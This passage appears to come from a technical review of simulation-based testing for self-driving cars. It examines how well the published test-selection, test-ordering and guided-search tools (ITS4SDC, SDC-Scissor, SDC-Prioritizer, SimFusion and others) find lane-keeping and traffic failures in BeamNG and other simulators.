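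Other data do not show such a strong effect. Güllü, Shah and Pfahl (2025), in *An LSTM-based Test Selection Method for Self-Driving Cars*, ran 10,000 Frenetic roads with BeamNG.AI at its moderate setting and trained SDC-Scissor's classifiers on the results. The best classifier was right 63% of the time, and always predicting a pass would have been right 61% of the time. Road length is one of SDC-Scissor's features, so a simple link between length and test result as strong as the one in the SensoDat sample should have made the classifiers much more accurate.

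The link in SensoDat may therefore reflect other differences between its 36 collections, such as a faster driver or a stricter oracle in the collections with short roads. Calculating the correlation within each collection would show whether it does.

Road length could also have a real effect. On a small map, a long road has to wind back and forth, which keeps the car slow. On a larger map, it can have several fast straights that end in sharp bends, so length could increase the risk. In either case, length is only a rough substitute for what matters, the car's speed when it reaches a difficult bend.

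### Predictors that read the road in order

Güllü and colleagues built their predictor, ITS4SDC, around this idea. When they compared passing and failing roads in their 10,000 tests, they found no clear difference in features such as the number of turns or the average angle. The order of the road segments distinguished them better. The car could handle a very sharp bend at the start of a road, before it had picked up speed, but a gentle bend after a straight could make it fail. When two bends came in a row, the first slowed the car for the second. A bend just before the goal was also harmless, because BeamNG.AI was already braking to stop.

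ITS4SDC therefore receives the whole road as a sequence. Each road in the dataset has 197 points, which gives 196 segments. The program computes each segment's length and its change in direction from the previous segment. It sets the first angle to zero, so the road's initial direction on the map makes no difference.

The model is a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a neural network that processes a sequence one step at a time and keeps a memory of earlier steps. It can therefore, in principle, learn that a bend is dangerous only when it follows a long straight. It processes each road in both directions because BeamNG.AI adjusts its speed to bends that are still ahead. The network has one layer of 220 memory cells, and adding layers or cells made it worse. It outputs a number between 0 and 1, with values above 0.5 counted as a predicted pass. Training went through the labelled roads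 400 times.

The published F1 scores for ITS4SDC measure how well it predicts passes. Predicting that every test passes would already score about 0.76. The table converts the published scores into approximate scores for predicting failures. The smaller dataset is the 3,559 tests that Khatiri and colleagues used. When training and testing used the same dataset, the researchers repeatedly trained a model on nine tenths of the tests and predicted the results of the rest.

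| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy | Accuracy of "every test passes" | F1 for failures | F1 of "every test fails" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 tests | the same dataset | 0.87 | 0.61 | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| 3,559 tests | the same dataset | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 10,000 tests | 3,559 tests | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| 3,559 tests | 10,000 tests | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.56 |

On the larger dataset, ITS4SDC was right 87% of the time, while SDC-Scissor's six classifiers averaged 61%. Both used the same roads and verdicts, so this is strong evidence that the order of bends and straights contains information that the summary features lose.

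In the other three rows, the model did little better than the rules without skill. Güllü and colleagues suggest that the smaller dataset had too few tests to train a neural network. That could explain the second and fourth rows but not the third, where the model was trained on all 10,000 tests. Both datasets had the same generator, driver, speed limit and tolerance, so a model that had learned which roads are difficult should have worked on both.

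One possible explanation is that the score of 0.87 is too high. Frenetic makes new roads by modifying old ones, so the model may have been tested on roads very similar to those in its training data. However, *ICST Tool Competition 2025* reports that 80% of the tests ITS4SDC picked from SensoDat failed, compared with 38% of random picks. Its set-up took only 0.3 seconds, so it seems to have used its existing model without retraining.

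The smaller dataset may instead be the problem. It could come from an older version of the simulator, or the points along its roads could be spaced differently, which would change every length and angle the model receives. Khatiri and colleagues' ceiling of 0.60 appears to come from the same 3,559 tests, so it may reflect that dataset rather than a limit on what road features can predict.

Güllü and colleagues also found that varying the tolerance between 20% and 100% of the car made no difference to the verdicts. Once a fifth of the car was off the road, it usually kept sliding on the grass, though it often recovered if less than that was off. A model trained at one tolerance should therefore work at others in this range. *A Robust LSTM-based Test Selection Method for Self-Driving Cars*, a later paper by Gullu, Shah and Pfahl, likewise reports that ITS4SDC is robust to changes in the tolerance.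 If the same is true of SensoDat, raising its tolerance from 0.5 to the contests' 0.85 would hardly change the share of its tests that fail.

The model is specific to one car. Cars differ in tyres, suspension and stability control, so Güllü and colleagues recommend collecting new training data for each vehicle. They did not test the model with a different risk factor.

The successor to ITS4SDC is a tool for ordering tests, which Gullu, Shah and Pfahl (2026), in *ITEP4SDC at the SBFT 2026 Tool Competition*, trained on SensoDat. It adds a third number for each segment, the curvature of the circle through three neighbouring points. If d₁, d₂ and d₃ are the distances between the points and A is the area of the triangle they form, the curvature is

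κ = 4A / (d₁·d₂·d₃)

The lengths and angles already determine this value, so it gives the network no new information. It may still make learning easier, because curvature is directly related to the speed at which a car can take a bend.

RoadGeom Transformer, presented in *RoadGeom Transformer-SDCTest at the SBFT 2025 Tool Competition* (Aryan, 2025), uses a different kind of network, a transformer, which compares every part of a sequence with every other part (self-attention). It can therefore relate a bend to a straight much earlier on the road without passing information through every step between them. Its inputs are the road's curvature profile, the relations between segments and patterns from past failures. The tool scores each test on both its predicted probability of failure and how much it differs from other tests, so it may rank an unusual test above one that is more likely to fail.

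RoadGeom Transformer selected tests of which 19% failed. Whether that is a good result depends on how many tests in the pool would fail. The rate would be nearly four times the average in a pool where 5% fail, but only half the average in a pool like SensoDat, where 39% do.

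## Does skipping or reordering tests find more failures in the same time?

Skipping or reordering tests found more failures in the same time in most of the published lane-keeping experiments. In six hours of simulation, a filter that skipped tests it predicted would pass found about a third more failures than random testing did. The best ordering tools put nearly all failing tests ahead of the passing ones. These results leave out some of the overhead, and all the experiments kept the driving software the same between training and testing, whereas a developer would change it.

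### Three experiments with SDC-Scissor

In *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software*, Birchler, Khatiri and colleagues compared SDC-Scissor with random testing in three experiments, all using BeamNG.AI at its moderate setting. The first two experiments used stored results. They trained a logistic regression model on 4,068 tests, half of which had failed, and sorted the remaining tests into pools with different proportions of failing tests.

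The first experiment fixed the number of tests. The program drew tests at random from a pool and kept those the model predicted would fail, until it had ten. Repeating this 30 times gave 300 tests per pool.

| Failure share in the pool | Failures, random choice | Failures, SDC-Scissor | Gain | Tests skipped | Skipped tests that would have failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | about 17 | 40 | 133% | 559 | 10 |
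| 70% | about 202 | 263 | 30% | 129 | 48 |

(The figures for random choice follow from the reported gains.) In a pool where half the tests failed, the gain was 50%.

The 133% gain in the 5% pool amounted to only 23 extra failures in 300 tests, while the 30% gain in the 70% pool amounted to 61. The 133% figure is also uncertain, because failure counts of 17 and 40 are compatible with a true gain of anywhere from about 30% to 300%. Skipping was much safer in the 5% pool, where fewer than 2% of the skipped tests would have failed, compared with 37% in the 70% pool.

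The second experiment fixed the number of failures instead. It counted how many tests each method had to run to find ten.

| Failure share in the pool | Random: tests | Random: time | SDC-Scissor: tests | SDC-Scissor: time | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 171 | 141 min | 98.5 | 84 min | 40% |
| 30% | 35 | 27 min | 19 | 14 min | 48% |
| 50% | 18.5 | 14 min | 14 | 10 min | 27% |
| 70% | 14 | 10 min | 11 | 7 min | 25% |

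The filter saved the most minutes where failures were rarest. Even there, about 88 of the 98.5 tests it selected passed, so most of the simulation time still went to tests that revealed no failure.

### Six hours of new roads

In the third experiment, a generator produced new roads for six hours. Random testing ran all of them. One filter used a model trained in advance. Another started with only 60 random tests and was retrained as new verdicts came in. The researchers later ran the skipped tests too, so the number of missed failures can be calculated from the reported precision and recall.

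| | Random | Pre-trained filter | Filter that kept learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests run | 472 | 405 | 378 |
| Failures found | 195 | 265 | 256 |
| Share of tests run that failed | 41% | 65% | 68% |
| Tests skipped | 0 | 309 | 588 |
| Skipped tests that would have failed | 0 | about 58 | about 177 |
| Time spent on generating and predicting | 2% | 10% | 16% |

The pre-trained filter found 36% more failures than random testing, and the other filter found 31% more. Part of this difference may be chance, because about 45% of the roads in each filtered run, including the skipped ones, would have made the car fail, compared with 41% in the random run. If the random run had also had 45%, it would have found about 213 failures, and the filters would have found only 24% and 20% more.

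The filter that kept learning found almost as many failures as the pre-trained one, even though it missed three times as many. The misses did little harm because making a new road takes little time compared with driving it. For a tester with an unlimited supply of roads, the number of failures found per hour matters more than the number missed.

The researchers left the training simulations and about a week of preparation out of the comparison. Leaving out the simulations makes little difference for the filter that started with 60 tests, because those were ordinary random tests and would themselves reveal about 25 failures. The pre-trained filter's training simulations would take about 71 hours, twelve times as long as the experiment.

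The choice of classifier matters too. In a separate comparison on the newer simulator version, tests chosen by logistic regression or a random forest failed 80% of the time, compared with 42.6% for tests chosen at random. The figure was only 40% for the support vector machine and naive Bayes, and 30% for the decision tree. But each percentage seems to rest on just ten tests, and random choice would find three or fewer failures in ten about a third of the time. The comparison gives testers reason not to assume that every standard classifier will help, but it doesn't show that these three are worse than random choice.

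### The 2025 selection contests

*ICST Tool Competition 2025* compared five selection tools with random choice on SensoDat's 36 collections of tests. Each tool received the verdicts for 80% of the tests in a collection and chose from the other 20%. The organisers looked up the results of the chosen tests, so they did not need to run new simulations.

The tools could choose as many tests as they liked, and the contest did not measure how many failures they missed. The last column below estimates the share of failures each tool found. On average, a tool chose from about 181 tests, of which about 69 would fail. The estimate multiplies the number of tests the tool chose by the share of those that failed, then divides by 69.

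| Tool | Tests chosen | Share that failed | Simulation time per failure | Estimated share of all failures found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITS4SDC | 68 | 80% | 65 s | 80% |
| DRVN | 14 | 74% | 73 s | 15% |
| Graph Selector | 72 | 54% | 116 s | 56% |
| CertiFail | 48 | 52% | 129 s | 36% |
| DETOUR | 68 | 47% | 124 s | 46% |
| Random choice | 88 | 38% | 156 s | 49% |

All five tools needed less simulation per failure than random selection. But random selection, which picked each test with a probability of one half, probably found more failures in total than DRVN, CertiFail and DETOUR. DRVN, the entry that Bartlett, Liem and Panichella (2025) describe in *DRVN at the ICST 2025 Tool Competition*, is the extreme case. Its selections were nearly as good as the winner's, but it selected so few tests that it missed about 59 of the 69 failures.

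ITS4SDC did well on both counts. It selects every road that its neural network classifies as unsafe (Güllü, Shah and Pfahl, 2025, *ITS4SDC at the ICST 2025 Tool Competition*), so it chose about as many tests as there were failures. Its results were also consistent. In every collection, at least 69% of the tests it chose failed, while random choice never exceeded 56%.

It is unclear how many different problems these failures represent. The tools scored about the same on the contest's diversity measure, but that measure is only the average curvature of the selected roads. A hundred copies of one road would score the same as a single copy, so a tool could win by finding the same failure repeatedly.

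The other contest that year attracted one tool, Aryan's RoadGeom Transformer, which the organisers compared only with random choice (Birchler, Klikovits and colleagues, 2025, *SBFT Tool Competition 2025*).

### How to score an order

A tester who only reorders a suite still runs every test, so every order finds the same failures in the end. What differs is how early they appear. The usual score is the average percentage of faults detected (APFD), which in these studies counts failing tests, not faults. If a suite has n tests, of which m fail, and TF₁ to TFₘ are the positions of the failing tests, then

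APFD = 1 − (TF₁ + … + TFₘ)/(n·m) + 1/(2n)

Suppose a suite has five tests:

| Test | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running time | 20 s | 60 s | 40 s | 30 s | 50 s |
| Verdict | pass | fail | pass | fail | pass |

In alphabetical order, the failures come second and fourth, so the APFD is 1 − 6/10 + 1/10 = 0.5. Random orders also average 0.5. With both failures first, the APFD is 1 − 3/10 + 1/10 = 0.8.

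No order of these five tests can score above 0.8. If m of n tests fail, the highest possible score is 1 − m/(2n), which drops further below 1 as more tests fail. A score of 0.8 is therefore perfect if 40% of the tests fail but mediocre if 1% do.

APFD treats short and long tests alike. The cost-aware version, APFDc, counts time instead of positions. For each failing test, it takes the fraction of the suite's running time that remains when that test is half finished, and averages these fractions. If D runs first and B second, the fractions are 185/200 and 140/200, and the average is 0.81.

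| Order | APFD | APFDc |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D, E | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| B, D, A, C, E | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| D, B, A, C, E | 0.80 | 0.81 |

The last two orders have the same APFD, but the last one has a higher APFDc because its first failure appears after 30 seconds instead of 60.

### SDC-Prioritizer: ordering without predictions

Birchler, Khatiri and colleagues (2023) present SDC-Prioritizer in *Single and Multi-objective Test Cases Prioritization for Self-driving Cars in Virtual Environments*. The tool runs unusual and quick tests first, without predicting which will fail. It describes each road by the same 16 features as SDC-Scissor and rescales them so that features with large values don't dominate. Because some features overlap, it combines them into ten independent ones, which retain 98% of the variation. It measures how different two tests are by the straight-line distance between their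 ten values.

A genetic algorithm then searches for a good ordering. Each candidate is a complete ordering of the suite, and the program keeps 100 at a time. To make a new candidate, it copies the first part of one ordering and adds the missing tests in the sequence they have in another. It sometimes also swaps two tests, moves one, or reverses a stretch. The search runs for 4,000 generations.

The simpler of its two versions has a single goal. It maximises the sum, over all positions i from the second onwards, of

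distance to the previous test / (running time × i)

Dividing by i gives early positions the most weight. The other version treats variety and time as separate goals, using the NSGA-II algorithm to maximise the sum of distance/i and minimise the sum of running time/i. The search produces a set of compromises, none of which beats another on both goals. The program picks the one closest to an ideal point that combines the best variety and the best time found.

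Both versions compare each test only with the one just before it, so an order that alternated between two very different kinds of road could score well without much variety. The study's greedy baseline avoids this by repeatedly picking the test with the greatest average distance from the tests already chosen, relative to its running time.

Birchler and colleagues tested the methods on roads driven by BeamNG.AI and by the more careful Driver.AI. The two-goal version came first in every dataset, with an average APFDc of about 0.825. The greedy method averaged 0.795, the single-goal version 0.765 and random order 0.499. The paper reports a gain over random order of 25.5%, but the difference between these averages is about 33 percentage points. The next table shows how many failures each method found in the first fifth of the running time.

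| Method | BeamNG.AI, cautious (312 failures) | Driver.AI (1,045 failures) |
|---|---|---|
| Two goals | 234 | 845 |
| Greedy | 203 | 760 |
| One goal | 176 | 719 |
| Best random order | 87 | 225 |

The search took about 12 minutes on average, which is at most 0.45% of the time needed to run a suite, according to the paper. The greedy method was about five times as fast.

(The study also reports 469 early failures for the moderate driver, against 154 for random order. Those figures can't refer to the full dataset, because a random order should reveal about 509 of its 2,543 failures in a fifth of the time.)

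For Driver.AI, the two-goal version found 81% of the failures in a fifth of the time without using any verdicts. This is surprisingly good, because SDC-Scissor's classifiers could barely predict Driver.AI's failures even with the same road features and thousands of verdicts to learn from. Road shape is therefore unlikely to explain the result.

The running times may explain the gain. Birchler and colleagues took them from earlier runs of the same tests, and a drive can be short because the car left its lane and the simulation stopped. Running short tests first would then partly mean running known failures first. Two other findings fit this explanation. The algorithm's worst compromises were those with the most variety and the longest early tests. Running times were also very repeatable, varying by only 1.67 seconds on average when the researchers ran 50 tests ten times each. Estimating the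 times from road length alone would show how much of the gain remains.

A tester who has running times from an earlier run also knows which tests failed in it. The obvious alternative is then to run those tests first, but the study doesn't include that baseline.

### The 2026 ordering contests

In 2026, the contests switched from selecting tests to ordering them. Entrants could compete at either ICST or SBFT, and each venue ranked its own entrants, according to the SDC Testing Competition's *Competition Overview*. The organisers drew test suites at random from SensoDat, each with 10 to 200 tests.

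ITEP4SDC, the successor to ITS4SDC, was the only entrant at SBFT and won. Gullu and colleagues designed it to estimate each road's chance of failure and run the riskiest roads first, regardless of running time. They plan to add the road's length and the estimated distance to the point of failure, so that among equally risky roads, those expected to fail soonest run first.

Four tools competed at ICST. RoadFury and RTE4SDC use transformers, and KSERESNET uses a convolutional network, which looks for local patterns along the road. *EagleSemble at the ICST 2026 Tool Competition* (Aquilino, Ritacco and Riccio, 2026) describes the fourth tool, EagleSemble, as a transformer-based tool that ranks roads by geometric features. The table combines the averages that Aryan and colleagues report for both venues.

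| Tool | Suites it could order | APFD | APFDc | Time to first failure | Time to last failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoadFury | 100% | 0.80 | 0.83 | 52 s | 55 min |
| ITEP4SDC | 14.3% | 0.79 | 0.83 | 55 s | 50 min |
| EagleSemble | 14.5% | 0.78 | 0.83 | 46 s | 34 min |
| RTE4SDC | 100% | 0.77 | 0.82 | 48 s | 63 min |
| KSERESNET | 100% | 0.62 | 0.65 | 78 s | 93 min |
| Random order | 100% | 0.50 | 0.52 | 146 s | 96 min |

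About 38% of the tests in these suites fail, so the highest possible APFD is about 0.81. An APFD of 0.80 puts RoadFury close to that maximum. RoadFury's first failure came after 52 seconds on average, about the length of one drive, so the first test it ran usually failed.

The APFDc values are slightly too high. The contest's formula ends with a correction of 1/(2m), which would be right only if failing tests took up all the running time. In the five-test example, the formula would give the best order 0.95 instead of 0.81. The error shrinks as the number of failures grows, and it explains most of the gap between random order's 0.52 and the expected 0.50.

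A more serious problem is that ITEP4SDC may have been trained on the same tests used to evaluate it. Gullu and colleagues trained it on SensoDat, the public dataset from which the contest drew its suites, and their paper doesn't mention holding any tests back from training. A network that had memorised the verdicts would rank those roads very well and new roads less well. ITS4SDC's 2025 result is better evidence because its developers had trained it on their own roads.

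Aryan and colleagues report that ITEP4SDC also failed to produce a valid order for 35,659 of 41,600 suites, and its scores cover only the rest. EagleSemble had the same problem, and nobody has published the cause. If a tester used random order whenever one of these tools failed, that tool's average APFD would be about 0.54, well below KSERESNET's 0.62. RoadFury is therefore the strongest tool in the table, but the ICST entrants probably ordered different random suites from those used at SBFT. The ICST results for random order and ITEP4SDC match the SBFT results to the last digit, so the organisers seem to have copied them.

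### Skip or reorder?

Reordering tests lets the tester decide during the run whether to skip the rest. If ITS4SDC's 68 chosen tests run first, they reveal the same 55 or so failures as they would if the other 113 were skipped. The tester can then stop and miss about 14 failures, or run the remaining tests and find them.

But reordering alone saves no computing time. An average suite in the 2026 contests takes about 98 minutes in any order. With RoadFury, the last failure appeared after 55 minutes, so the remaining 43 minutes of tests revealed no more failures. The tester can't know this at the 55-minute mark, since a test that looks safe may still fail. Reordering does let a developer start investigating the first failure sooner, after one minute instead of two and a half.

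If the whole suite fits into the available time, such as one night, reordering is the better policy. If it doesn't, some tests will go unrun anyway, so it makes sense to start with those most likely to fail. If the generator can keep producing new roads, there is no complete suite to finish, so skipping is the natural choice.

Skipping is most dangerous when the filter's mistakes follow a pattern. If a model wrongly predicts that the car will handle one kind of bend, the filter will reject roads with that bend in every campaign, however many the generator makes. A tester can check for this by running a random sample of the rejected tests. In the six-hour experiment, a random sample of 31 of the 309 tests skipped by the pre-trained filter would take less than half an hour to run and would contain about six failures, enough to show that the filter was discarding many.

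Changes to the driving software make this problem worse. After a change, developers mainly want to find tests that used to pass and now fail. A model trained on the old verdicts predicts that those tests will pass, so a filter would tend to skip them and a ranking to put them last. Reordered tests would still run eventually. None of the experiments above measured this effect, because none compared two versions of a driving agent, even though several of the papers present their tools as aids to regression testing.

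### One simulator and mostly one driver

All the results above come from the BeamNG simulator, and all except SDC-Prioritizer's tests with Driver.AI used BeamNG.AI on empty roads. The contests shared one dataset, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement across separate datasets would be. Such results can change considerably with the dataset. Güllü and colleagues found that ITS4SDC's accuracy fell from 87% to 63% on a second one.

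Researchers have begun working with other driving software. An abstract in the programme of SANER (2026), a software engineering conference, describes a method that groups similar roads, keeps representatives of each group and ranks them by geometric complexity, driving difficulty and past failures. The researchers tested it with several driving systems in the Udacity simulator and report much less redundancy without a loss of variety. Because the method removes roads that resemble others, rather than roads predicted to pass, it could also reduce repeated failures, which the contests' main scores reward.

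## Can generators and simulators avoid uninformative runs?

Generators and simulators can avoid some uninformative runs. In the best published case, the share of tests that failed rose from 20% to 60% with the same three hours of testing. Other methods still produce mostly passing tests but make each run shorter. The filters described earlier choose among roads that have already been generated, while the methods below change how a program creates its scenes or how much simulation each scene gets. Most of the evidence comes from driving systems in traffic, and it covers fewer systems and repetitions than the lane-keeping results.

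### How guided search works

Guided search uses the results of earlier simulations to decide what to simulate next. The search inside SimFusion, the tool by Sorokin and colleagues, is typical. In one of its scenes, a pedestrian crosses a straight road in front of the car. Three numbers define each version of the scene: the car's target speed, the pedestrian's speed and the distance at which the pedestrian starts walking. The search has five steps:

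1. It picks 20 versions spread evenly over the permitted values.
2. It simulates each version and scores how close the car came to failing, based on its distance from the pedestrian and its speed.
3. It compares a few versions at a time and makes the better ones parents.
4. It mixes the numbers of two parents, and sometimes changes one slightly, until it has 20 new versions.
5. It simulates those, keeps the best, and goes back to step 3 until the time runs out.

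The search depends on the scores, because a pass or fail verdict alone doesn't show which passing tests came closer to failing. If the car misses the pedestrian by 1.5 metres in one test and by 8 metres in another, both tests pass, but the first is a much better starting point.

In the first round, the search has no earlier results to guide it, so its tests fail about as often as random ones. If 5% of random versions fail, the first 20 contain one failure on average, with a 36% chance of containing none. Later rounds find failures more often, but slow simulators leave time for only a few. In the pedestrian scene, the search completed about 18 rounds of 20 tests using only its slow simulator. With the motion planner FrenetiX, it completed only seven rounds of ten, so a seventh of the tests were unguided.

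Even with guidance, therefore, most tests passed, with 80% passing in the pedestrian scene and 78% with FrenetiX. The share that pass can be much higher when only collisions count as failures. *Synthetic vs. Real*, by Song, Bensoussan and Mousavi, describes DeepScenario, a public dataset whose makers used several optimisation strategies to look for dangerous scenes for Apollo. Of its 33,530 scenes, 1,050 (3%) are collisions.

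The choice of score also affects which scenes the search produces. In *Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Pham, Yang and Yang (2024) tested Apollo with one score that counted the obstacles it failed to detect and another that counted newly active neurons in its detection networks, on the theory that unfamiliar scenes activate unfamiliar parts of a network. Searches using the first score placed obstacles all around the car, while those using the second placed most of them on its left. More neuron activity did not go along with more missed obstacles, so it was a poor guide to detection failures. It was also slow to measure, and they had to run the simulator at a fifth of normal speed.

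They also saved time by stopping most drives early. They first ran each of 1,200 scenes for five seconds, long enough to show whether Apollo detected the obstacles. They then continued selected scenes for up to 45 seconds, favouring those with undetected obstacles close to the car's path. They found 11 bad outcomes, including eight collisions. In one, Apollo turned left into a deer that it never detected, although it avoided a pedestrian of normal height in the same place. Because most scenes never ran to the end, 11 in 1,200 is not a failure rate.

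### Why a search can settle on one kind of failure

A search with several scores usually keeps the Pareto front, the tests that no other test beats on every score. In *Can Search-Based Testing with Pareto Optimization Effectively Cover Failure-Revealing Test Inputs?*, Sorokin, Safin and Nejati (2024) argue that this selection prevents the search from finding the full range of failures.

Suppose a self-parking car fails a test if it comes within 1 metre of a pedestrian while moving faster than 0.5 m/s. On a graph of distance against speed, the failing tests fill an area. The search favours short distances and high speeds. A test at 0.8 metres and 1 m/s fails, but another at 0.3 metres and 2 m/s is closer and faster, so the search drops the first and varies the second. The tests it ends up with lie along one edge of the area and leave the rest uncovered. The failures it dropped may have different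 causes from those it kept.

To measure this, the researchers ran tests on an even grid across all the settings and recorded which ones failed. They then averaged the distance from each of these known failures to the nearest failure that a search had found. Suppose the known failures occur at pedestrian speeds of 0.6, 1.0, 1.4 and 1.8 m/s. A search that finds fifty failures, all at 1.8 m/s, has an average distance of 0.6 m/s. A search that finds only two, at 0.8 and 1.5 m/s, has an average distance of 0.2 m/s, so it covers the failures better.

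The researchers applied this measure to an industrial parking system made by Bosch and to a program that recognises handwritten digits, each with three definitions of failure. With the parking system, random testing covered the failures better than the genetic algorithm NSGA-II under one definition and equally well under the other two. With the digit program, random testing was better under all three. Rewarding unusual tests and replacing part of the population reduced NSGA-II's disadvantage by 52% on average, but NSGA-II still did not beat random testing.

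These results measure the spread of failures, and a guided search may still find many more failures per hour than random testing. The parking scene had only three settings, so random tests could cover it fairly densely. With ten settings and rare failures, random testing might find too few failures to cover much of their range. Even so, a high failure share from a guided search may come from many variations on one problem. SimFusion also uses NSGA-II, so this objection applies to its results too.

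### Replacing some simulations with predictions

A surrogate model is a learned model that predicts a simulation's result with little compute, so the simulation doesn't have to run. In *Test Generation Strategies for Building Failure Models and Explaining Spurious Failures* (2023), Jodat, Chandar and colleagues skip a simulation only when the predicted result is clearly above or below the pass threshold.

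Their method needs a score that is zero or higher for a pass and negative for a fail. The program first simulates a batch of tests, trains a model on four fifths of them, and uses the model's average error on the remaining fifth as the margin of error. For each new test, the program predicts the score and adds and subtracts the margin. With a margin of 2, a test with a predicted score of 8 should score between 6 and 10, so the program records a pass without running it. A test with a predicted score of −1 could score anywhere from −3 to 1, so the program simulates it and retrains the model with the result. The best version trains seven types of model and always uses the one with the smallest current error.

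Because the margin is an average error, many predictions are off by more than the margin. If the errors follow a bell curve, about 42% of them exceed it. A test with a predicted score just above 2 would then have a 21% chance of failing, although the program would skip it as a safe pass. At a predicted score of 8, the chance is below 0.1%. Testers who need to miss fewer failures could double the margin, but they would have to run more simulations.

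On 12 requirements for small control programs, an average of 1.4% of the resulting labels were wrong. Even this low error rate could mean missing a large share of the failures. If 5% of tests fail and every wrong label is a missed failure, the method misses 28% of the failures.

Jodat and colleagues wanted to explain failures and, in particular, identify those caused by unreasonable tests. Their program used labelled tests of an aircraft autopilot to derive a rule that the aircraft fails to climb to the required altitude when its nose points down and the throttle is nearly closed. The aircraft's handbook confirms that it cannot climb in that state, so such tests reveal no fault in the autopilot. A generator could use such rules to avoid impossible tests, which would save simulation time and engineers' time.

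None of the systems in that study was a car. *Reflections on Surrogate-Assisted Search-Based Testing* (2023), which includes a replication on an industrial driver-assistance system, concludes that surrogates make guided search considerably better at finding failures, but warns that some of these failures may come from invalid or unrealistic tests.

### SimFusion: choosing between a fast and a slow simulator

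A surrogate for a driving system has to predict the combined result of perception, planning, control and traffic. SimFusion only has to predict whether a fast and a slow simulator would give the same verdict on a test. It runs the test in the fast simulator if the predicted probability of agreement is above 0.8, and in the slow one otherwise. Failures from the fast simulator count only if the slow one confirms them.

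Sorokin and colleagues tested it on two driving systems. For Autoware Mini, the slow simulator was CARLA, which produces laser-scanner data and models the car as a solid body. The fast one gives the software the exact positions of obstacles and models the car with only one front and one rear wheel. For FrenetiX, the slow simulator was BeamNG.tech and the fast one was CommonRoad, which is two-dimensional. The fast simulators ran tests 1.8 to 4 times as fast as the slow ones.

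There were three scenes, each with its own oracle:

- In the pedestrian scene, Autoware Mini fails if it comes too close to the pedestrian while moving.
- In the cut-in scene, a slower car moves into Autoware Mini's lane. The test fails if the two cars are ever less than half a second from colliding at their current speeds.
- In the motorway scene, FrenetiX has to change lanes. It fails if it comes within half a metre of another vehicle or ends up more than 2 metres from its goal.

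The researchers ran 592 scenes in both simulators to train SimFusion. The two simulators gave the same result in 78.5% of the scenes for Autoware Mini and 62.3% for FrenetiX, and nearly all of these matching results were passes. Only 1.7% of the scenes failed in both. Collecting these data took 7.4 hours for Autoware Mini, and SimFusion makes up for that time by the second test campaign.

The main experiment compared SimFusion with the fast simulator alone, the slow simulator alone, and the surrogate method of Jodat and colleagues. All four used the same guided search and had the same amount of time. The table gives averages over six runs, with the failure share in brackets.

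| Method | Pedestrian: failures | Cut-in: failures | FrenetiX: failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast simulator only | 17 (2%) | 0 (0%) | 6 (2%) |
| Slow simulator only | 76 (20%) | 129 (40%) | 16 (22%) |
| Surrogate | 164 (55%) | 88 (10%) | 37 (15%) |
| SimFusion | 247 (60%) | 177 (58%) | 44 (37%) |

(The surrogate's shares include tests whose results it only predicted, so its 10% in the cut-in scene cost less simulation than the figure suggests.)

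The fast simulator alone found almost no failures, despite running the most tests in two of the three scenes. It leaves out the sensors and detailed physics that cause many failures, so its scores misdirected the search.

SimFusion found the most failures in every scene. It needed 31% fewer slow simulations than the slow simulator alone, and used about 1.1 per failure, compared with 3.4. However, these figures seem to leave out the slow runs that confirmed failures from the fast simulator, and the paper's time comparison excludes those runs.

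The researchers also grouped the failures by characteristics such as the car's speed and how close it came to others. The next table shows the share of these groups in which each method found at least one failure.

| Method | Pedestrian | Cut-in | FrenetiX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast simulator only | 23% | 0% | 22% |
| Slow simulator only | 60% | 83% | 77% |
| Surrogate | 11% | 17% | 55% |
| SimFusion | 94% | 100% | 88% |

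In the pedestrian scene, the surrogate method found 164 failures, compared with 76 for the slow simulator alone, but covered less than a fifth as many groups. It processed fewer tests, 310 compared with 360, so saved simulations can't explain its higher count. It may have settled early on one set of conditions that reliably made the car fail. A developer would probably learn more from the slow simulator's failures.

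### How much does SimFusion's prediction contribute?

SimFusion's advantage comes mostly from mixing two simulators rather than from predicting when they will agree. It found only 22% more failures with FrenetiX, and 17% more with Autoware Mini, than a version that chose the simulator at random instead of using the prediction. With FrenetiX, the random version must have found about 36 failures per run, compared with 16 for the slow simulator alone and 44 for SimFusion, so mixing the simulators accounts for about 70% of the gain. The paper attributes the gain to the learned prediction, but its experiment supports that for only the remaining 30%.

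It is unclear why mixing simulators helps so much. Running more tests cannot be the whole reason, because in the cut-in scene SimFusion found more failures than the slow simulator alone with slightly fewer tests. Sorokin and colleagues suggest that each simulator draws the search towards different scenes. If so, a tester could get much of the benefit by choosing between simulators at random, without collecting any training data, although this would send more of the risky scenes to the simulator that misses their failures.

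The classifier's scores also suggest a modest contribution. In the pedestrian scene, its F1 score was 0.87, while always predicting agreement would score 0.88 if the simulators agree on 78.5% of scenes. For FrenetiX, the classifier scored 0.75 and always predicting agreement would score 0.77, though the classifier had higher precision. SimFusion's decisions may be better than these scores suggest, because its cutoff of 0.8 means it uses the fast simulator only when the predicted chance of agreement is high.

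The paper reports that SimFusion's lead over the best alternative was statistically significant, with a large effect, in all three scenes. The individual runs don't support this for FrenetiX, where SimFusion found between 37 and 48 failures per run and the surrogate found between 16 and 56. When each SimFusion run is compared with each surrogate run, SimFusion found more failures in only 20 of 36 comparisons, counting ties as half. Its lead over using only the slow simulator is clear, since the best run with that method found only 26 failures.

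SimFusion also misses failures. When the researchers took a sample of tests that had passed in the fast simulator and reran them in the slow one, 20% failed in the pedestrian scene and 16% failed with FrenetiX. Applied to all of SimFusion's fast runs, these rates imply up to about 34 missed failures per run in the pedestrian scene and 10 with FrenetiX. These misses are acceptable given how many more failures SimFusion finds, provided nobody treats a pass in the fast simulator as evidence that the car is safe.

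### Foresee: looking for near misses in passing tests

If a car narrowly avoids a cyclist, a small change to the scene might have caused a collision. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Naziri, Lambertenghi and colleagues, 2025) presents Foresee, a tool that looks for such near misses in tests that passed and reruns only the seconds around them, with small changes.

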